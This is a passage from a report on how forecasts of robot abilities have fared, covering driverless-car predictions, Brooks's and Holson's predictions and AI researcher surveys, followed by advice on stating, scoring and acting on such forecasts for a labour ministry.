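Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The estimate assumes that people run the factories and excludes the effect of robots helping to build more robots. Three million humanoids working 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed would do the work of about 1.9 million people on eight-hour shifts, a small fraction of the billions who do physical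 work.

Robots other than humanoids could spread sooner. Manufacturers already build far more robot arms than humanoids, and drone makers in Ukraine grew from small workshops to producing more than 2 million drones a year. A language model that can control an ordinary arm could also control arms that companies already own, so a forecast for tasks that need only an arm should not include a delay for humanoid production to increase.

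## How forecasts of robot abilities have turned out

Some published dates for physical tasks are now old enough to check. They have been wrong in both directions, sometimes about the same technology.

### The driverless cars of 2021

In August 2016, Ford announced that it would have fully autonomous cars, without steering wheels or pedals, in a ride-hailing service in 2021. Ford never launched the service, and it abandoned its self-driving venture in 2022. In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025, with about 30 cars and an employee in the front of each.

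Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT who has founded several robot companies, keeps a list of 20 such predictions that executives made around 2017. By the time of his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), 18 of the 20 had come due and none had come true.

These eighteen misses count as closer to one failure, because the executives were all betting on the same kind of software. Whether a forecast missed also depends on what it promised. Waymo's 2020 opening in Phoenix was early enough to fulfill a forecast of one small service somewhere, but people in 2017 mostly imagined cars that a family could buy or that would go anywhere. The worst errors were about how fast driverless services would spread.

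Short-range promises have varied just as much. In October 2025, Musk said Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. A month later, Tesla planned to double its fleet there to about 60. Waymo had promised to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did so. Both companies were forecasting the same kind of service over the same period, so a company's record of keeping its promises may be a better guide to its forecasts than the technology involved.

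### Brooks's own predictions

Brooks made dated predictions of his own on 1 January 2018 and has promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, dates from mid-2026. Its main predictions about physical tasks are these:

| Prediction | Earliest date | Position in mid-2026, according to Brooks |
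|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo heading for ten cities; scored as correct |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No repeatable demonstration of even one task; scored as correct |
| Robots in use that carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2028 | No plausible demonstration; scored as correct |
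| A robot on sale that can get around almost any US home | 2030, or 2035 at an affordable price | No laboratory demonstration; open |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Open |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a major US city | 2032 | Open, but disputed |

The last row shows the clearest problem with Brooks's forecasts. He accepts that by 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032. He doesn't count the forecast as a miss, because people still help the cars. Remote staff tell a stuck car what to do, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gives his objection some support. Waymo's cars asked for human confirmation at so many dark traffic lights that the requests piled up and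 stationary cars blocked junctions.

But Brooks now counts services with remote help for the 50-city prediction. If he applied that rule to both predictions, one would almost certainly succeed and the other would be eight years too late. Brooks, the best-known critic of the executives who expected driverless taxis too soon, expected them too late.

"No earlier than" predictions are also easy to get right, because they are correct as long as the event doesn't happen before the date. Someone who wrote "not before 2028" beside every hard task would score well without knowing much about any of them. A better test is how soon the event happens after the date. By that test, Brooks thinks he has been slightly too optimistic overall. For example, he expected more research on care robots than anyone has funded.

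He also judged the two robotics predictions for 2028 about eighteen months early, shortly before GPT-6 Astra changed expectations of what language models could do with robots. His judgments will probably still hold, because a care robot in regular use by the end of 2027 would need much more than a better model.

### Fifteen chores and eighteen months

Benjie Holson, another roboticist, made the opposite mistake. The five events in his challenge, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), covered doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs. Each event had a bronze, a silver and a gold task. To win, a robot had to complete the task by itself, in one uncut video, within ten times Holson's own time.

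Holson chose the tasks by asking what robots of the time lacked. They had little sense of force or touch, could do little with their fingers beyond opening and closing them, and seemed accurate only to within 1 to 3 cm. Handling towels and T-shirts doesn't take more than that, but spreading peanut butter or turning a key seemed to, so Holson expected these tasks to require new techniques.

He later told Scientific American that he had expected some bronze medals within a month or two, silver and gold over the next six months, and the hardest tasks after a year to 18 months. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 in about three months.

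Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company tuned its existing model on new demonstrations, using under nine hours of them for most tasks. An ordinary vision-language model tuned without the company's robot pretraining completed none of the tasks. The robots lacked touch, as Holson had said, but he was wrong that the tasks needed it. A camera near the fingers shows the bread sinking under the knife, and the model can apparently learn from that how hard to press.

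The result is a little weaker than it sounds. The eleven seem to include peeling an orange, which the company doesn't count and which the robot did with a forbidden tool. The robot also picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson's rules had it start in the robot's grip. More importantly, one good video was enough to win. The robot's average success rate was 52%, but a robot that succeeds only 10% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Holson's contest measured when a task first became possible, which comes long before a robot can do it dependably.

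Estimates of Holson's error also rely partly on his memory of what he predicted. His original post gave dates for only two tasks. He expected a robot to get through a door with a round knob by December, and IHMC Robotics had done it by mid-October. He expected a robot to be able to hang up a dress shirt in three to ten years, which doesn't fit the eighteen-month timetable he described later. He thought the shirt would be hard partly because it would be difficult to build a strong, dexterous hand small enough to fit inside a sleeve. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt the shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

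Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. The demonstrations changed his mind because he had expected it to be a long time before a robot could do anything useful in a human space, even once. He still expects it to take a long time to get from a video to a product. He points out that Google's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. A robot that works in the video may fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data as the one before.

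His new estimate is a lower limit, like most of Brooks's. Only a home robot that arrives before about 2032 could prove it wrong.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys have an advantage over both men's lists, because the organisers fixed the tasks in advance and asked hundreds of people. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when various tasks would become feasible. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the exact wording. A task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, lists the years by which the median respondent gave each task an even chance. Three of the tasks needed a robot body:

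| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as quickly as a typical clothing-shop worker | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Apparently not met |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2026 | 2032 | Probably met |
| Build any Lego set from its pieces and instructions, with general-purpose hardware | 2026 | 2027 | Apparently not met |

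The 5 km race is the surprising case. A humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, according to Scientific American. *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (Ibrahim and Chan, 2026) reports that robots in Beijing beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record that August. Neither was a 5 km race, and the best human runners go roughly 5% faster over 5 km than over a half-marathon, so a robot that barely broke the longer record could still lose. But the survey asks only whether a leading laboratory could win such a race within a year. One very probably could, since robots have beaten human records at both a much shorter and a much longer distance. The 2016 respondents' forecast was about right, and the 2022 respondents' forecast was about six years too late.

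The verdict on the laundry forecast depends on speed. Robots have folded simple garments with high success rates, but they typically take several times as long as people. They also still need human help, although adding the start-up Weave's own data to the model's pretraining halved the number of interventions per load when Weave tested laundry robots with Physical Intelligence. Alexander's table shortens the task to folding as well as the best humans, which drops the speed requirement and raises the standard of quality, so someone scoring from the table could reach a different verdict from someone scoring from the full question.

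The Lego task requires a robot that can build any set, so one that builds a single set it has practised doesn't qualify. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey, found that respondents were more optimistic about this task than respondents in 2016 had been, and nothing since has justified the increased optimism. As of February 2026, Epoch AI's reviewers still placed the related job of assembling flat-pack furniture at the earliest stage of research.

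Some tasks also stayed about the same number of years away from one survey to the next. Laundry was about five and a half years away in 2016 and five years away in 2022, and the race was ten years away both times. Alexander suggests that respondents may choose a number of years that sounds suitable for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. Across all 32 tasks, the median date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, half the shift needed to keep the distance constant. The date for Lego moved only one year later, so the pattern doesn't hold for every task. Grace and colleagues found that the dates for 15 of 18 tasks were later in 2023 than in 2016.

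The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents gave the year by which a task would have a 50% chance of being achieved, and the others gave the chance that it would be achieved by certain years. The second group's answers consistently implied later dates. For machines that outperform people at every task, they implied a wait of 34 years, compared with 17 for the first group. A single median date for laundry therefore looks more precise than the opinions behind it.

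Respondents' forecasts were less accurate for tasks that don't require a robot body. By Alexander's count, nine of the tasks in the 2022 survey had already been achieved or soon were, all before the median forecast date. Experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so early. The order in which experts expected tasks to be achieved was barely correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order.

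### Panels and forecasting sites

Forecasting tournaments should eventually provide the best evidence, because they fix a question, a deadline and a scoring rule before anyone knows the answer. They have produced few results about robots so far. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) every month.

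In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster expected driverless ride-hailing to have a share below 7% by 2027. He compares the technology to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to deal with regulations city by city. He still expects driverless cars to take over nearly the whole market eventually. Nobody can score the 2027 forecast yet.

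By spring 2026 the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel's questions on robotics were added too recently to be much help in judging accuracy.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a longer record. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by an average of 1.25 points across all questions, but by only 0.88 on the AI questions. AI may be harder to predict, or the site's AI questions may just be harder than its others. The analysis doesn't separate questions about robots from questions about software.

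One of the site's most popular questions is when a single AI will be able to answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Even if software passed every written test, the question would stay open until a robot could assemble the Lego set. The forecast may therefore be a date for robot dexterity, even if readers take it as a date for machine intelligence.

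### Which methods have done best elsewhere

Studies of older technology forecasts cover far more cases. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short horizons did better than long ones. More of the events that experts forecast eventually happened, but numerical methods were better at predicting when events would happen. Simple models also beat expert estimates in forecasts of energy costs.

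The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but the data didn't show why.

These results depend on how much error is allowed. One rule used in this kind of research counts a dated forecast as a success if the actual wait is within 30% of the predicted wait. By that rule, the 2016 survey succeeded on the race, which took about ten years as predicted, and failed on laundry, whose window closed in early 2023. Its Lego forecast could still succeed until 2029, though under a stricter rule it would have failed by next year. The 2022 survey failed on the race because the wait was four years instead of ten.

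*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluates military forecasts from the 1990s about technology in 2020. Experts compared each forecast with what had been achieved and judged the forecasts quite accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects. This is some reason to trust long-range forecasts of what robots will perceive more than forecasts of how they will handle objects, although weapons and household robots differ in many ways.

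Forecasts about AI in general have a much poorer record. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third were for 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts. Human-level AI had not arrived, so Armstrong and Sotala could judge most dates only by their consistency and by the failure of the older ones. Laundry and Lego tasks are better subjects for forecasts because people can agree on whether a robot has completed them.

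### Early demonstrations and late services

Holson's chores and the driverless cars suggest that demonstrations tend to come sooner than people expect, and dependable services later than they expect. A plausible reason is that a demonstration needs only one method to work once, and the forecaster may not have thought of that method, as Holson hadn't thought of judging force by sight. A service also has to be reliable, affordable, fast and officially permitted.

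Suppose five teams each try a different route to a first demonstration, and each has an independent 20% chance of succeeding within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. Now suppose a service has five requirements, each with an independent 80% chance of being ready within five years. The chance that all five are ready is only 33%. A forecaster who considers only one typical route or requirement will therefore underestimate the chance of the demonstration and overestimate the chance of the service.

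People also infer too much from demonstrations. Commenting on the half-marathon, Brooks told Scientific American that a robot's performance at one thing "fools us into thinking" it has a human's general competence. A person who can run that well can usually fold a shirt, but the running robot may not be able to.

The pattern has plenty of exceptions, though. The 2016 researchers' forecast for laundry was too early, and no robot seems to have built an arbitrary Lego set. Brooks predicted that robots would take at least ten years to do several tasks like helping an elderly person out of bed in regular use, and eight years later he found no repeatable demonstration of that task. In these cases even the demonstrations have been slow to arrive. Services have also beaten some forecasts. Waymo reached San Francisco years before Brooks's date and kept its promises for 2025. Whether a service looks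 late depends on whose forecast it is compared with, since company executives have reasons to promise early dates and critics have a reputation for caution to maintain.

The famous cases are also a biased sample. Reporters wrote about Holson's challenge because robots beat it so quickly, and they would probably have ignored it if it had gone unbeaten for two years. Holson had picked tasks he thought someone would soon manage, so his list left out most chores that were far from possible. Brooks's list of executives has the opposite bias, because bold promises are easier to find and remember than cautious ones.

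The survey tasks avoid most of this selection, since the researchers chose them before anyone knew the outcomes and kept them in later surveys. But only three involve a robot body. One was about on time by the 2016 forecasts, one is more than five years late and one is due this year. The running task may have come first because the robots didn't have to handle objects. Three tasks are too few to establish a general lag between demonstrations and services, and the surveys never asked the same people to forecast both.

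## How to state such forecasts for policy

Brooks's forecast for driverless taxis and Holson's timetable for chores are both hard to score today. An official about to spend money based on a forecast needs a written claim that someone else could check later without asking the forecaster to explain it.

### Name the event and plan for the test's retirement

Playground's forecasts for late 2027 are more specific than most because they name a test, a group of tasks, a date and a success rate. But the headline "nine in ten of the hardest tasks" leaves out who runs the trials, how many there are, how long the robot may take and whether the system must be publicly released. Such conditions matter a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's widely varying scores on the simulated RoboDojo benchmark showed.

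A version that a stranger could check might read: "By 23 November 2027, someone other than the developer of a publicly available AI system will have run it through at least 100 trials of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks under the official limits, and the system will have fully completed the task in at least half of those trials."

The forecaster also has to say what happens to the forecast if nobody runs the test, and Robocurve has reportedly shelved this one already. It is best to store the objects and scoring rules and pay a laboratory to repeat the test on the forecast date. At current speeds and prices, 100 attempts would take about five hours and $1,200 in model fees, so most of the expense would be the robots and the staff who reset them. A successor test can substitute if several older models have scores on both tests. If neither option is possible, the forecaster should publicly declare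 the forecast void.

Voiding a forecast should be a last resort because it distorts the record. Organisers tend to retire a test once systems do well on it, so the voided forecasts would often be the ones where progress was fast. Leaving them out would make forecasters who predicted slow progress look more accurate than they were.

Playground's two figures are also conditional forecasts, since each assumes that a certain pace continues without estimating how likely that is. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, shows how easily readers lose sight of such conditions. In August 2022, the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession. Its rules required it to assume that the government would do nothing about household energy bills, although most people expected help. A ministry needs an unconditional forecast, so somebody has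 to put probabilities on the conditions.

### Show everything that was tried

A forecaster who tries several starting dates and publishes only one hides the most important choice. Here are five periods for measuring the pace of Playground's index, each with the forecast it implies for November 2027. Every forecast starts from today's 10% success rate and uses the rough conversion from ratings to completed tasks inferred earlier.

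| Period used to measure the pace | Odds of outscoring a rival double every | Hardest tasks completed a year later |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to August 2026 | 9.5 months | 16% |
| 3 September to 8 November 2026 | 7 months | 19% |
| October 2024 to August 2026 | 6 months | 21% |
| Two years to November 2026 | 5 months | 24% |
| 1 September to 23 November 2026 | 5 weeks | 91% |

Four of the five results are close together, but they shouldn't count as four independent pieces of evidence against the last one, because the periods overlap and three of them end before the two November releases that changed the result. An official can still see from the table that the 91% depends on including a particular fortnight.

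The form of the curve needs the same treatment. If a fifth of the hardest tasks were out of reach for the year, the fast forecast would fall from 91% to 74%, but the slow one only from 24% to 23%. An official worried about the fast case should therefore ask whether any of the tasks look impossible, though one who expects the slow case can ignore the question.

British civil servants already use an assumptions log to document the assumptions behind an analysis. Under *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guidance on quality in analysis, the log describes each assumption, its effect and its reliability, and records who made it, when and why, and who approved it. The log for a robot forecast would include the starting date, the conversion from ratings to tasks and the ceiling. It should come with the raw scores and the number of trials behind each, so that others can refit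 the line.

Similarly, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks its authors for a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each main finding and of how well that evidence agrees (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*).

### Let past errors set the width

After setting the central figures, the forecaster has to decide how far the outcome could stray from them. The Bank of England's fan charts show the risk of judging this by intuition. The charts, introduced in the 1990s, surround each economic forecast with shaded bands that widen into the future. The Bank's rate-setting committee started from the size of its past errors, then widened or skewed the bands to match its view of the risks.

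Bernanke found that these adjustments had little or no explicit basis in data and gave a false sense of precision. The charts also communicated poorly, since the media rarely showed them and the public largely ignored them. He recommended replacing them with the record of past errors, an analysis of recent errors and a few alternative scenarios.

The Bank has since moved in that direction. Reuters (2026) reported that in April 2026 it replaced its single forecast with three scenarios because of uncertainty about the war in Iran. Former members of the rate-setting committee told Central Banking that this was still the best approach (*BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*). These former members are hardly neutral, and nobody has yet shown that scenarios lead to better decisions than fan charts did.

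People who forecast robot performance have almost no record of past errors to publish. Until they have one, they could widen their intervals by 40%, the amount Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts needed, and cite the source. That figure may be wrong for robots, but it is easier to criticise and improve than a width chosen by judgement.

A wider interval allows for ordinary scatter around a trend but not for a change in the trend itself, which Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate. A forecaster should therefore give explicit probabilities for a slowdown and a speed-up. Progress in robot scores has recently both slowed and sped up. The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats slower, steady and much faster AI progress up to 2030 as plausible. A ministry setting a budget also has to decide how likely each possibility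 is.

Those weights will be judgements, and readers should be able to see that. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* tell intelligence analysts to separate judgements that rest on information from those that rest only on assumptions. Experts choosing the weights should each write down their own estimates before the discussion starts, as the IPCC guidance advises, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Publishing the spread of those estimates would also show officials how much the experts disagree.

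### Forecast the score, the transfer and the service separately

A labour ministry uses a RoboDojo-RC score only as a stand-in for whether robots could do somebody's job. *The AQuA Book* calls this surrogate data and warns that it adds uncertainty on top of any measurement error. Analysts can sometimes estimate the extra uncertainty from what experts know about how the surrogate relates to the real quantity.

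For robots, that link is weak and may change over time. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks AI could handle in OpenAI's work grew far more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. If so, a correction that was right in June would have been too small by October. That case concerns office and research work, but the gap between robots' benchmark scores and their performance on real jobs could widen in the same way.

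The remedy is to publish three separate probabilities for the test score, success in unfamiliar places and commercial use. Where one outcome depends on another, the forecaster can estimate the probability of each step separately, as the IPCC guidance suggests. Suppose there is a 45% chance that a system passes the test by a given date, and a one-in-three chance that a system good enough to pass would also succeed in unfamiliar workplaces. The chance of both is 15%. An official who disagrees can then say which of the two estimates looks wrong.

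The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, rate AI on nine five-level scales, including one for manipulation and one for robotic intelligence. Both were at level 2, while language was at level 3. Separate ratings keep officials from mistaking progress in chatbots for progress in robots, but five levels are too coarse to define the outcome that a one-year forecast predicts.

### Print the number beside the word

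"Likely" means different things to different official bodies. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a "probability yardstick" of seven terms, and the IPCC has its own scale. The same probability can get quite different descriptions:

| Probability | UK intelligence yardstick | IPCC scale |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Remote chance | Very unlikely |
| 15% | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
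| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 45% | Realistic possibility | About as likely as not |
| 60% | Likely or probable | About as likely as not |
| 85% | Highly likely | Likely |
| 97% | Almost certain | Very likely |

Intelligence analysts prefer words to numbers because most of their judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure like 55% would look too exact. The yardstick also discourages phrases such as "might happen", which commit the analyst to nothing. A robot forecast comes partly from data and partly from judgement, so it makes sense to give both the word and the number.

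Neither scale shows how solid the probability is. A 45% chance could come from thousands of similar cases or from six model releases. British analysts therefore add a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low, based on their information, how rigorously they have analysed it and how quickly the situation is changing. For a robot forecast made in late 2026, limited information and rapid change would probably both lower the rating. The analysts also have to explain the rating, so an official can see what new evidence would change the forecast.

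The IPCC states confidence and probability separately, but its system has been hard to use. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, reports criticism that IPCC authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its three sets of terms remain unclear. A ministry would do better with one probability, one confidence rating and a sentence of explanation than with the full IPCC vocabulary.

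Officials may worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

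On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no stated uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal hedge. The drop for the range was not statistically significant. Trust in the report's writers was practically the same with the range as without it, and fell slightly with the hedge. A repeat of the experiment also found that the hedge reduced trust in the number, but found no loss of trust in the writers.

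This is good evidence for giving ranges instead of vague warnings, but it doesn't fully cover robot forecasts. The first experiment used numbers about the present or the past, and the unemployment range was only about 5% either way. Readers may react differently to a forecast that runs from 16% to 91%.

### Score old forecasts and retire them on time

The simplest way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

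(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance that a system will complete half of the hardest tasks, and another gives 90%. If the system does, the first forecaster scores 0.49 and the second scores 0.01. If it doesn't, they score 0.09 and 0.81. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

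Because the score squares the error, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Claiming 10% to look decisive would worsen the expected score to 0.25, and claiming 60% to attract attention would worsen it to 0.30.

One score is weak evidence of skill, since a good forecaster will sometimes give a 30% chance to an event that happens. Officials need an average over many forecasts, preferably unrelated ones, unlike the executives' eighteen predictions, which were all about driverless cars. Forecasting results on several tests run by different organisations would measure skill more fairly than forecasting many thresholds on one test.

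The Bank of England publicly assessed its own forecasts in its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Staff compared them with rival forecasts, using only data available at the time. The Bank had done at least as well as the alternatives over the past decade, but it had predicted too much unemployment since 2015. Its forecasts from mid-2021 had also missed the inflation peak of late 2022 by more than eight percentage points, and later energy price rises explained about half of that error. The Bank has already changed how it models energy, which is evidence that evaluating forecasts leads forecasters to change their methods, but not yet that the new methods produce better forecasts.

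A forecast should also have an expiry date. *The AQuA Book* suggests a "sunset date" after which nobody should use an analysis. For the RoboDojo-RC forecasts, six months would be reasonable. By late May 2027, Playground's fast pace would bring the record rating to about 2,680 and the slow pace to about 2,200. That 480-point gap is much larger than the 281 points added by the two November releases, so by then the scores should show fairly clearly which pace is closer.

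Forecasters should refit the trend from scratch at each revision. Bernanke criticised the Bank of England's habit of slightly adjusting its previous forecast, because this can hide a change in how the economy works. Someone forecasting robot performance who raised an August 2026 forecast by a few points after each release would have had the same problem in November.

### Deciding before the range narrows

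A ministry can retrain workers too early or too late. If it had believed the executives who promised driverless cars by 2021, it might have paid taxi drivers to retrain for a change that hadn't reached most of them five years later, and some would have given up good incomes needlessly. If it waits until robots are taking jobs, people may be out of work for a year or more before the first courses open.

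An invented example shows how to compare these mistakes. Suppose a full retraining programme costs £50 million, and preparing one by designing courses and signing agreements with colleges costs £10 million. If robots arrive early and the ministry has done nothing, unemployment costs another £200 million. If the ministry has prepared, it can react faster and that loss falls to £40 million. If robots arrive late, a programme that starts now is wasted.

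| Choice | Cost if robots arrive late | Cost if robots arrive early |
|---|---|---|
| Start the full programme now | £50 million | £50 million |
| Prepare, then start when a trigger is met | £10 million | £100 million |
| Do nothing until jobs disappear | £0 | £250 million |

Let *p* be the chance of early arrival. The expected costs in millions are 50 for the full programme, 10 + 90*p* for preparing and 250*p* for doing nothing. Preparing has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between about 6% and 44%. Forecasters who put *p* anywhere in that range could agree to prepare, even if they disagree about almost everything else. Bernanke describes similar reasoning in central banking, where policymakers may take out some "insurance" against a bad outcome even if they don't expect it.

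Preparing pays off only if the ministry decides beforehand what will make it act. Otherwise, officials can always find a reason to wait for the next result. The thresholds below are illustrations:

| Observed result | What the ministry does |
|---|---|
| A system completes half of the hardest test tasks in 100 independent trials | Pays for robot trials in ten local workplaces |
| Robots succeed in 90% of trials in those workplaces without training on site | Opens the courses it has prepared |
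| Robots do the work commercially in 100 workplaces for six months, at or below the cost of wages | Expands to the full programme |

The first trigger provides information about transfer that the test score can't. The last is the most reliable sign that jobs are at risk, but it could come too late. If courses take 18 months to expand and the number of workplaces using the robots doubles every six months, 100 workplaces would become 800 by the time the extra course places opened. A ministry whose colleges are slow to expand should therefore act on weaker evidence than one whose colleges can expand quickly.

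Early triggers will cause more false alarms, which were common when Ho and colleagues simulated detecting a change in pace quickly. The first action on the list should therefore be cheap and easy to reverse. Requiring a result from a second laboratory would also help, though it would add some delay.

Many officials would still rather have a single number. The economist Charles Manski, who calls presenting uncertain estimates as exact "incredible certitude", has retold a story in which an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a range for a forecast and Johnson replied that ranges were for cattle. Johnson's complaint is partly fair. An official who learns only that robots will complete between 16% and 91% of a set of tasks can't tell what to do next, and the fan charts' small audience suggests that charting uncertainty doesn't help much by itself.

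But a single number would hide the problem. An official who heard "24%" might do nothing, and one who heard "91%" might start the full programme, although both figures come from the same index on the same day. A range is useful when the forecaster weights the forecasts within it and compares it with the point at which the decision would change. If the whole range falls on one side of that point, the official can decide without waiting for a better forecast. If the range crosses that point, the ministry knows which question to fund research on.

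### A statement for a labour ministry

To turn Playground's two forecasts into advice, the forecaster needs the probability that a system will complete at least half of the hardest tasks by 23 November 2027. The table adds a slower case and one in which the fast pace lasts six months. For each of the four cases, it gives a central forecast and the chance of reaching half. These chances assume that progress is as uneven as it was between this autumn's record-holders, with the 40% correction from cost forecasts added. They are rough because only five steps separate those record-holders.

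The last three columns are pure judgement. They show how a cautious, a middling and a bold forecaster might weight the four cases.

| Pace until November 2027 | Central forecast | Chance of half or more | Cautious weights | Middle weights | Bold weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, as in the year to August 2026 | 16% | 18% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Two-year pace | 24% | 26% | 55% | 40% | 20% |
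| Fast for six months, then two-year pace | 65% | 63% | 15% | 30% | 35% |
| Fast all year | 91% | 91% | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| **Overall chance of half or more** | | | **33%** | **46%** | **65%** |

The middle column gives the two-year pace the most weight because older technologies usually followed their longer-term trends and the fast pace depends on two releases. It still gives the two fast cases a combined 45%, because two rival companies made large gains at almost the same time and language models have only just taken the lead. A forecaster who thinks companies have barely started training these models for robots would use weights closer to those in the bold column.

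With the middle weights, an 80% range for the share of tasks completed runs from no progress at all to about 94%. That range is nearly useless to a ministry. The chance of passing a stated threshold is easier to act on, so the statement uses that:

> There is a realistic possibility (about 45%) that by 23 November 2027 a publicly available AI system will complete at least half of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a test on real robots, in 100 or more independent trials. The best language model now completes about a tenth. The 45% depends on how long we judge this autumn's rapid progress will last, and other reasonable judgements give 33% to 65%. Confidence is low because the rapid progress comes mainly from two releases. It is highly unlikely (about 15%) that a system will do equally well by then in workplaces where it has not trained. There is only a remote chance (under 5%) that robots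 will be doing such varied work commercially in more than 100 workplaces in this country by then. The last two figures are judgements based on little data. The ministry should prepare retraining courses now and pay for places only if robots succeed in local trials. If the operator of RoboDojo-RC has closed the test, the ministry will pay a laboratory to repeat it. This forecast expires on 24 May 2027.

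The 15% comes from the middle weights and the one-in-three chance of transfer assumed earlier. The cautious weights would give 11% and the bold ones 22%. If the ministry treats success in unfamiliar workplaces as early arrival, which probably exaggerates the danger, all three figures fall within the 6% to 44% range where preparing is the cheapest choice. The advice would change only if the ministry combined the bold weights with a much higher chance of transfer. If that chance were 70%, the chance of early arrival would be about 45%, just enough to justify starting the full programme now. For this ministry, trials in a few local workplaces would therefore be a better use of money than a more precise forecast of the test score.
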